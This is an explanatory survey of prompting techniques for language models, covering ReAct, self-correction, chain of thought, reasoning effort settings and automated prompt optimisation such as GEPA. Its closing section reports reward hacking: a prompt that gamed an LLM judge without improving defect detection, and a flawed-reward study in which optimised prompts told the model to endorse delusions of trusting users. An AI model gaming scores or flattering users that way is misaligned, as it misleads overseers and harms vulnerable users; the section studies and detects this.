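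Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, examined this dependence by changing the examples while keeping the tasks the same. They moved all the thoughts to the start, replaced them with uninformative "placebo" text, swapped object names for synonyms, or took both examples from another type of task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

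| Model | Standard ReAct | Thoughts at start | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeds because its examples resemble the task, and that the content of the thoughts matters little. The last column is strong evidence for the first claim, although a lack of relevant commands in the substituted examples may explain part of the drop. For heating tasks, for instance, they used examples of putting objects somewhere, which may never have included the heating command.

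The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Placebo thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4 scored higher with them, but they reduced the number of tasks on which Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four models, succeeded from 34 to 18 out of 60.

Including one example of every task type in the prompt, with the matching one last, partly fixed the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored 32.0%, GPT-4 23.3% and Claude 3 Opus 50.0%, all fairly close to standard ReAct. However, longer prompts use many input tokens in a loop, because every call resends the whole history. Verma and colleagues used about 14 million input tokens for 134 tasks, or roughly 100,000 per task.

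The experiments date from spring 2024 and used no reasoning models, so the size of the effect may differ now. A developer can check a current model by running the same tasks with examples from a different task type.

### Criticising and retrying

Another approach is to have the model improve its answer after writing it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which the same model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The criticism has to name a specific fault and a remedy. For example, if the model has written a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N, a useful criticism would be that the formula N(N + 1)/2 is faster.

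Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, but this average mixes different kinds of score. In the dialogue task, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of head-to-head comparisons and its first drafts won 25.4%, so the 49-point difference isn't a gain in accuracy. On maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Gains exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

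*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) makes more use of outside signals. A model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a note about what went wrong. The next attempt starts afresh with up to three of these notes in the prompt. A ReAct agent with notes completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated attempts, while one that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts. ALFWorld is a game that could restart after every failure, but an agent cannot start afresh once it has sent an email or made a payment.

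For programming tasks, GPT-4 wrote its own tests, ran its code against them and revised the code after a failure. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The quality of the tests explains the difference. The procedure stops as soon as the code passes the model's tests, and code that passed was still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

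Shinn and colleagues also ran Reflexion without tests on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with full Reflexion and 52% with Reflexion without tests. It did worse without tests because it kept editing code that was already correct. Each Reflexion result differs from the single-attempt result by only four problems, but the differences fit a wider pattern.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction without outside feedback. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, which took three calls for one round and five for two.

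| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | After one round (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

Asking an accurate model to review its answers is risky because it has few wrong answers to fix. GPT-4 initially got 95.5% of answers right and 4.5% wrong. If a review spoils 1% of the right answers, it has to fix about 21% of the wrong ones to break even. The wording of the review request also matters. On 200 GSM8K questions, one version lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round, while another lowered it to 91.0%, or one fewer correct answer.

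Earlier studies had found gains because their software stopped revising once the model's answer matched the correct one, so a right answer was never changed to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would fix half the errors and raise the score to 87.9%. Nearly all of the gain could therefore come from the extra guesses.

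Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts in its text, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to include all of them. Putting this requirement in the first prompt produced 81.8% coverage of the concepts with one call, compared with 61.1% for the original procedure with seven calls. When the model then reviewed the better draft, coverage fell to 75.1%.

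The other comparison was between debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, and a simple majority vote. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%. A new procedure should therefore have to beat both a well-written single prompt and a majority vote that uses the same number of responses.

These results come from 2023 models, and researchers disagree about how general they are. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in self-correction. When a program can run the code or check the sum, its result is more reliable than the model's own assessment.

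### From prompts to models and software

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes Self-Refine as test-time scaling, or spending more computation on an answer without further training. Reasoning models do much of this within one response. They can split a problem, try an alternative and revise a result without a prompt telling them how. Voting is still a separate step, because software has to collect and compare several responses.

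ReAct has become a common design for agent software, in which ordinary code runs the cycle of model calls and tool calls. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes ReAct as a general paradigm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents Tree of Thoughts as a way for agents to plan.

Developers also combine the procedures. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a ReAct agent inside a Reflexion loop. An evaluator scores the agent's history after each action, and if the score is zero, the model writes a new plan. The software keeps only the three most recent plans.

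## Deciding whether to ask a current model for steps

The large gains from chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 came from models that usually answered at once unless the prompt led them to reason. Many current models reason without being asked, so asking for steps may raise the cost with little benefit. A developer can check whether a model does this by sending it some questions without asking for steps. Some models show their steps in the reply, and OpenAI returns a count of reasoning tokens with each response.

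| What the model does | Task | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before every answer | Any | Leave out the request and choose an effort level |
| Writes steps in its reply unprompted | Any | Leave out the request, and remove any instruction to give only the answer |
| Answers at once | Calculation, formal logic, tracking a series of changes | Ask for steps, or have the model write a program and run it |
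| Answers at once | Recall, everyday judgement, reading comprehension | Ask for the answer alone |
| Answers at once and is small or old | Calculation | Ask for steps and add worked examples |

Developers should test these starting points on their own model and task, because most of the evidence for them comes from models released by early 2025.

### Which tasks benefit

The main evidence for dividing by task comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues' *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones, across 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

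Published results may favour prompts that worked, so the team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were almost zero on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. A developer can look for a similar sign by running a sample of questions with steps and checking whether the replies contain any calculation. The subject alone is a poor guide, because some legal questions also gained from chain of thought.

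In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Planning the solution means turning the story into 48 ÷ 1.2, and executing it means calculating the answer, 40. Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a Python program. Then the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through it in steps, or a Python interpreter ran it.

Working through the plan in steps accounted for much more of the gain from chain of thought than having a plan did, and using the interpreter did better still in most cases. Software is therefore a better choice than written steps wherever it can do the calculation. Written steps also help little with a question like one from CommonsenseQA, which asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The model has nothing to calculate and only needs to connect the description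 with a waterfall.

Reasoning can even make answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* looked at tasks that people do worse when they think in words. On one of them, the accuracy of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview was 36.3% below that of GPT-4o when GPT-4o was not asked for steps. Because these are different models, reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

### Higher averages, less steady answers

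Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured repeatability as well as average accuracy. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. The table shows the change in percentage points when the step-by-step prompt replaced the direct one.

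| Model | Average accuracy | Share of questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | No significant change |
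| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

When asked for steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right more often on average, but it answered 34 fewer questions correctly in all 25 trials. Both can happen because a small drop in accuracy on an easy question makes the model much less likely to get it right every time.

Suppose a test has two questions. Without steps, a model always gets the easy one right and gets the hard one right in 20% of trials. With steps, it gets the easy one right in 96% of trials and the hard one in 60%. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. But the probability of answering the easy question correctly 25 times in a row falls from 1 to 0.96²⁵, or about 0.36, and for the hard question it stays close to zero.

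Steps probably make the answers to easy questions less certain because they give the model more chances to go wrong. A direct answer can be a single letter, and on an easy question nearly all the probability may be on the right letter. A chain of thought has many more tokens, and an unlucky choice of any one of them can change the answer.

Voting can correct such errors. If they are independent, a majority vote over five chains would get the easy question right 99.94% of the time, and the probability of 25 correct answers in a row would be about 0.985.

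Asking for steps also made the non-reasoning models take 35% to 600% longer to reply than they did with direct answers, or about 5 to 15 seconds more. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds more, for a gain of about three points at best.

Meincke and colleagues also tested a third condition, with no added instruction. Many models reasoned anyway, and asking those models for steps had little impact. Some of the gain in the table therefore reflects the harm done by forbidding explanation in the baseline. A developer working with a non-reasoning model could avoid that harm by deleting "just give the answer" from the prompt.

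### Models that already write steps

A model's usual behaviour can matter more than its size, as a comparison of three small models released in 2024 shows. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the mathematics-tuned Mathstral and the general-purpose models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In one problem, someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills a litre, and pours the rest into 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. Given only the problem, Mathstral calculated 6 litres of water from the orange drink and 9 from the pineapple drink, and answered 15. Llama first answered "16 liters" and then began to reason. It reached 15 on the way but went back to 16. Reasoning after the answer is of little use, so Llama had more to gain than Mathstral from a prompt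 that put the steps first.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. The researchers requested steps by starting the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". The last two columns show the best result from prompts with 1 to 16 worked examples, taken either from the dataset or from the model's own correct solutions.

| Model | Problem only | Request for steps | Dataset examples | Model's own examples |
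|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Asking for steps added 14.1 points for Llama but only 2.3 for each of the other two models. Examples from the dataset raised Llama's score but lowered Mathstral's by nearly 10 points, even though the table shows the best of many set-ups. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that such examples distract a model by making it copy an unfamiliar style. The last column supports this explanation, because Mathstral's score barely fell when the examples were in its own style.

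The case against examples is weaker for Qwen. The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with dataset examples, but its results table includes a score of 87.6%, only one point below the score without examples.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found much the same with larger models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters or more. Every prompt asked for steps, so the experiments measured what examples add to that request. For strong models, examples usually added nothing. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected the largest Qwen model, which suggests that it made little use of them.

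Examples did help weaker models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. This fits the results from 2022, when examples with reasoning worked better than the request alone. Both newer studies covered only mathematics, where strong models have already learned the usual methods, so examples may help more on unfamiliar tasks.

### When software has to read the answer

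Some of the apparent benefit of examples comes from formatting. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the answer, and one common scoring method looks for that pattern. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same solutions again after asking the model to return only its final answer as a number. These are the results for Qwen:

| Dataset examples in the prompt | Accuracy with pattern search (%) | Replies without a valid answer (%) | Accuracy after asking for the number (%) |
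|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

The extra examples mostly taught Qwen to write hash signs. This greatly raised its score under the pattern search, but its accuracy at solving the problems ended slightly lower. Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in widely used scoring software, which took the last number in a reply as the answer even though the prompt had told the model to put the answer in a box. Correcting this raised the scores of prompts without examples above those of prompts with them.

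In practical use, an answer in the wrong place is a real failure if another program has to read it. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household scenes. Some questions asked how things would look from another viewpoint. Others asked for a map of the objects and their containers in JSON, a data format that a program rejects over a stray sentence or a missing bracket.

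Asking for reasoning reduced the share of valid JSON in 11 of the 13 models. Mistral 7B fell the most, from 70.4% to 7.3%. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to introductory reasoning, which left fewer of the limited tokens for the JSON.

Asking for steps could help a model on one task and harm it on another. With English prompts, it raised Qwen3.5-Flash's score by 23.8 points on the viewpoint questions but lowered it by 19.6 on the maps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 32.4 points on the viewpoint questions and 5.3 on the maps. A developer who tested only the viewpoint questions would have decided to ask both models for steps, and Qwen3.5-Flash would then have produced worse maps.

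One remedy for invalid answers is a second call that asks only for the formatted answer, as in zero-shot chain of thought. On GSM8K, with one example in the prompt, this cut Qwen's invalid answers from 96.5% to 0.1%.

Reasoning models avoid part of the problem because they keep their reasoning separate from the visible reply, but the reasoning still counts towards the limit on output tokens. If it uses up the limit, OpenAI returns a response marked incomplete, possibly with no visible text, and still charges for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns of the same failure and advises developers to save money by lowering the thinking level rather than the token limit, because a small limit only cuts the response off.

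### Choosing an effort level

Developers now mostly use a setting to control how much a reasoning model reasons. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its o-series, an early family of reasoning models, to avoid the phrase "think step by step" because the models already reasoned that way. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 suggests prompts for matters such as initiative, writing style and how much testing to do, but none for step-by-step reasoning.

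The advice is different when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* tells developers who set the effort to "none" to encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering. So the same model can belong in different rows of the table at the start of this section, depending on its settings.

OpenAI currently describes these levels, though not every model supports all of them:

| Effort | Suggested uses |
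|---|---|
| None | Voice, fast information retrieval, classification |
| Low | Data analysis, drafting, customer support |
| Medium | Coding with tools, research, spreadsheets and slides |
| High | Hard reasoning, complex debugging, deep planning |
| Extra high | Security and code review, long research tasks |
| Maximum | The most complex tasks |

Some models also have a "minimal" level, while GPT-6.2 Astra, like GPT-6 Astra, rejects "none".

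Google gives similar advice for its Gemini models. It recommends minimal or low thinking for a question such as where DeepMind was founded, the default for comparing electric and hybrid cars, and the maximum for competition mathematics. Both companies' advice broadly agrees with the experiments, in which reasoning helped little with recall and a lot with mathematics. But the advice covers whole categories of work, and within a given level the models already adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of each request.

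With GPT-6, an application can change the effort level during a conversation, raising it for a difficult request and lowering it again for routine ones. A support system could use low effort to give opening hours and high effort to work out a partial refund, if the application has a way to distinguish the two requests.

Higher effort settings cost more because both companies charge for reasoning tokens, including those the customer never sees. OpenAI advises developers to test medium and high effort on complex work, and to use extra high only when their own tests show enough benefit to justify the added time and cost. These tests should run each case several times and check the format as well as the answer, because average accuracy may not reveal that answers have become less repeatable or that more outputs are invalid.

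## Searching for a better prompt automatically

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases by hand to see which best prompted a model to reason. Prompt search automates this trial and error.

### The problem in symbols

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem in a form that fits most of the methods. With the model's parameters fixed, the aim is to find the prompt

p* = arg maxₚ E[μ(fₚ(x), m)], using at most B rollouts.

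Here x is an input, fₚ(x) is the system's output with prompt p, and m is the information needed to judge that output, such as the correct answer. The metric μ uses m to score the output from 0 to 1, and E is the average over all the tasks the system will be given. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring.

Nobody can compute that average, because most of the tasks lie in the future. A search uses the average over n available examples instead:

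V(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ μ(fₚ(xᵢ), mᵢ).

This estimate takes a lot of compute, since scoring 20 prompts on 300 examples requires 6,000 rollouts. It is also noisy. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in scores between prompts into real differences in quality and chance variation in the model's responses.

Suppose a developer scores a set of prompts, all with true accuracies around 60%, on 100 independent responses each. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Differences in true accuracy account for about 81% of the variance in the scores if the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 4% if they have a standard deviation of 1 point, in which case the search mostly selects lucky prompts. The winning prompt's score also tends to be higher than its true accuracy, so the final test needs held-out data.

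### How the methods propose prompts

Zhou and Cheng (2026) begin their account of the field in *Explore More, Validate Less* with AutoPrompt, which adds "trigger" tokens to the input of a model that fills in blanks. AutoPrompt chooses these tokens using gradients, which measure how the score would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, and the chosen tokens may not make sense to a reader.

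Later methods have a language model write the candidates, so they work through an ordinary text interface. Suppose a shop uses the prompt "Sort this complaint into billing, delivery or product." The model files "You charged me twice for a parcel that never came" under delivery, but the shop wants it under billing. The methods give the proposing model different material to work with:

| Method | What the proposing model receives | What it writes |
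|---|---|---|
| APE | Complaints with their correct labels | Several instructions that would produce those labels |
| OPRO | Earlier prompts with their scores | A new prompt meant to score higher |
| ProTeGi | The current prompt and some of its errors | A criticism, then a revised prompt |
| EvoPrompt | Prompts from a population | Variations and combinations of them |
| Promptbreeder | Prompts and the instructions used to vary them | New versions of both |

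APE ranks its instructions by score. OPRO also shows the model which earlier attempts did well, but the model cannot tell from a score of 71% why the other 29% failed. ProTeGi produces a criticism of the prompt, for example that it gives no rule for complaints with two subjects. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes such criticisms as natural-language "gradients", because they indicate a direction for the next change. The comparison is loose, since following a criticism is not guaranteed to raise the score. ProTeGi therefore keeps several of the best prompts at each round and concentrates its tests on promising ones.

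TextGrad extends written criticism to systems with several steps. If a system gives a wrong answer because it searched for the wrong document, TextGrad can turn criticism of the answer into criticism of the search query, then use that to revise the prompt that produced the query.

DSPy is a framework for writing such multi-step programs. MIPROv2, an optimiser built into it, tunes the instruction and the worked examples of every module, or model call, together. It first collects candidate instructions and sets of examples that led to correct answers. With 18 of each, one module has 324 possible pairs and a program with two modules has about 105,000 combinations. MIPROv2 tries some of them, updates a statistical model of which choices go with high scores, and uses that model to pick the next combinations.

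### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with an evolving pool of prompts. It works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation example.
2. Choose a parent from the pool.
3. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set. Record its reasoning, tool calls and outputs, along with a score and any written feedback.
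4. Show this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites one instruction.
5. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. Score a surviving version on every validation example and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest validation average.

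Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with batches of three examples. In a program with several modules, GEPA revises the modules' instructions one at a time. The written feedback comes from the scoring process. For example, code that fails to compile gets a score of zero whatever the fault, but the compiler's error message can identify the line to fix.

One of the systems used to test GEPA answers questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The prompt for its second search was originally one line, which told the model to write a query based on the question and a summary of the first article. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice on searching for information missing from the first article. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the new prompt tells the model to search for the region.

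The choice of parent in step 2 gives the method the second half of its name. A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Suppose the pool contains three prompts, tested on three examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Wrong | 0.67 |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.33 |
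| C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.33 |

B and C have the same average, but GEPA keeps B as a possible parent because it is the only prompt that solves example 3. C ties with A for best on example 1, but A also solves example 2, so GEPA drops C. It then picks a parent from the remaining prompts with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each is best, so A has a two-thirds chance and B has one third. Sen's version of the rule removes any prompt whose solved examples are a subset of another prompt's.

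B may contain a useful instruction that A lacks, and a later rewrite can build on it. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would never return to B. GEPA's selection rule can also preserve a prompt that solved one example by luck, but Agrawal and colleagues found that the rule helped overall. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the starting prompts averaged 48.8%. GEPA raised this to 61.3%, compared with 54.9% when it always revised the best prompt and 54.0% when it kept the best four.

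GEPA can also merge two candidates from a multi-step program. If one descendant of the starting program has a better search instruction and another has a better instruction for writing the answer, the merged candidate has both. When the two parents changed the same instruction in different ways, the merged candidate uses the version from the parent with the higher score.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and other searches

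Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average scores more likely. GRPO changes the model's parameters and had 24,000 rollouts for each task. These are the test scores, in per cent, for Qwen3 8B without merging:

| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
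|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions across several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: precise output instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: finding evidence for a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
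| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and lost on AIME. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's full rollout budgets averaged about a sixth of GRPO's. It used most of its rollouts for validation, and only 79 to 737 had supplied feedback for rewriting prompts when it reached its best result. These counts exclude the calls that rewrote the prompts.

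The result is strong evidence that prompt search can use rollouts more efficiently than reinforcement learning when they are scarce. It is weaker evidence about how well each method can eventually perform, because the comparison used one fairly small model and a fixed length of training. GRPO also trained only a small set of added parameters in the main experiments, although the gap was similar when it trained all the model's parameters on a shorter version of the HoVer program.

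On GPT-4.1 Mini, whose parameters the team could not train, the average rose from 53.0% to 58.7% with MIPROv2, 59.1% with TextGrad and 65.2% with GEPA. Merging raised GEPA's average to 66.4%. The team gave GEPA and MIPROv2 nearly the same number of rollouts for each task. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, because MIPROv2's prompts consist mostly of worked examples.

All these searches started from minimal prompts, which left plenty to improve. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares automated search with manual prompt writing. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, one GEPA run raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a manually improved prompt added 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

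Among the optimisers compared in *PrefPO* (2026), GEPA did best on only two of nine tasks. MIPROv2 did best on three, and a method that learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs did best on four.

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) tests a simpler alternative, in which a coding agent reads a fixed collection of examples and writes a prompt in one pass. Given the same data, the agent beat GEPA on three of four benchmarks. On simulated telecom support, the agent's prompt scored 39.2%, the original prompt 19.2% and GEPA's prompt 17.5%. When GEPA also had a separate validation set and could run new trials, it overtook the agent on retail support, by 46.7% to 40.0%, but still scored only 15.8% on telecom. An elaborate search is therefore worth using only if it beats a single careful rewrite by a capable model.

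### Merging, feedback and validation in 2026

Merging had mixed results in the original experiments. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 1.1 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's by about 2.5, and Qwen3 8B's IFBench score fell from 38.6% to 28.2%. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by varying when merging could begin and how it resolved conflicting instructions. Merging could begin immediately, after three rounds without progress, or after a third of the budget had been used. To resolve a conflict, GEPA kept the better parent's instruction, joined the two, or had a model write a new one.

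They tested all nine settings on five datasets with both models. For each of the ten combinations of model and dataset, at least one setting beat GEPA without merging. This is weaker evidence for merging than it seems, because if merging had no effect, the ten runs would differ only by luck and the unmerged run would come first one time in ten. The probability that it never came first in the ten combinations would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Six different settings produced at least one of the wins, so the results do not identify one that a developer could adopt.

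GEPA's results depend partly on luck. When Zhao and colleagues ran it without merging under different random seeds, its test scores had a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 points on the noisier tasks. On IFBench with Qwen3 8B, the standard deviation was 2.2 points, more than GEPA's original 1.7-point gain there. Its 19-point lead over GRPO on HotpotQA is far too large to be explained by this variation.

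Three of the 90 merged runs scored at least 20 points below the unmerged run, and the worst scored almost 36 points below it. The large drops did not recur when the team reran the Qwen settings that had produced them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that joining two long instructions can confuse a small model, and that a merge can pair a well-developed instruction in one module with a poor one in another.

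Rewriting produced most of the gains. With Qwen3 8B, the average rewrite improved the validation score about ten times as much as the average merge did. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average merge slightly lowered the score. Later rewrites may still build on a merged prompt, but a developer probably loses little by leaving merging off at first.

The team also could not reliably tell good merges from bad ones without running them. They gave a classifier 16 features of the prompts, including overlap in wording and a language model's ratings, and it predicted barely better than chance whether a merged prompt would pass GEPA's test.

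The small-batch test often passes rewrites that are no better than their parent prompts. In *AdaGEPA*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 458 rewrites that had beaten their parents on three examples. On the full validation set, 233 (51%) were better than their parents, 54 were equal and 171 were worse.

Three examples are too few to filter out rewrites that don't help. Suppose a rewrite is no better than its parent, and each independently solves any example half the time. They tie on a batch of three with probability 20/64, so the rewrite scores higher and passes the filter with probability (1 − 20/64)/2, or about 34%.

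Chen and colleagues tried to improve the rewrites by choosing better examples. GEPA draws its three feedback examples in shuffled order, regardless of the parent prompt's weaknesses. AdaGEPA replaces at most one of them with an example aimed at a known weakness. If a prompt for tracking a customer's requests often misidentifies what the customer wants, AdaGEPA can pick a dialogue that tests this. It uses stored results to choose the example, so it needs no extra model calls for this step.

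In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 Mini did the tasks and GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts. AdaGEPA's average final validation score was higher than GEPA's on all six benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.0 points over five paired runs. Two further studies on one of the benchmarks, a set of customer-service dialogues, suggest that AdaGEPA's advantage is mainly speed. It led by 1.8 and 1.6 points halfway through the budget, but finished 0.4 points behind in one study and level in the other.

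Targeting mattered in these experiments. On the same dialogues, replacing one example at random did not help. Replacing the whole batch with difficult or neglected examples helped at first, but then progress stalled.

Zhou and Cheng instead save rollouts by delaying full validation and running it on fewer prompts. GEPA scores each rewrite on the full validation set as soon as it passes a small-batch test. Zhou and Cheng's method first builds a pool of 100 prompts using only small-batch tests, and it can rewrite prompts that have not been fully validated. It then fully validates 20 prompts from the pool, compared with 30 for GEPA in their experiments. The better of its two versions beat the other methods in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

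One version used a trained predictor to choose which prompts to validate, and the other validated the starting prompt and 19 others chosen at random. Neither was consistently better. Random choice does well here because the search needs only a good prompt, not the best one. If the ten best prompts are all among the 99 new ones, a random 19 has a 19% chance of including the best one and an 89% chance of including at least one of the ten.

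### What the score leaves out

A search favours prompts that raise μ, even if μ rewards the wrong thing. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompts still had to contain everything needed to solve the problems. GEPA added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, around the formatting instruction. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

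This also happens by accident when the metric is a poor stand-in for the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that identified defects and explained its findings, while another language model judged the explanations. A prompt change that adopted vocabulary the judge rated highly raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

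Even a sound metric can reward something narrower than a developer expects. Part of GEPA's gain on MATH-500 came from learning the benchmark's answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. Learning the format is useful if other software needs it, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

Wahi suggests planting a few impossible cases in the test set, with reference answers that no honest reasoning would produce. If the system "passes" one, someone should check whether it has gained access to the answers. Ordinary code can also reject a prompt whose outputs break the required format, even if the judge approves it.

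One advantage of a prompt over trained parameters is that a person can read it. Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusions when the user trusted the model's advice, but not when the user checked it. GEPA's prompt set out this policy openly, with separate instructions for "believers" and "sceptics". Across the three tasks, prompts that often led the model to exploit the flawed reward usually described the exploit, and did so more reliably than the chains of thought of models trained by reinforcement learning.

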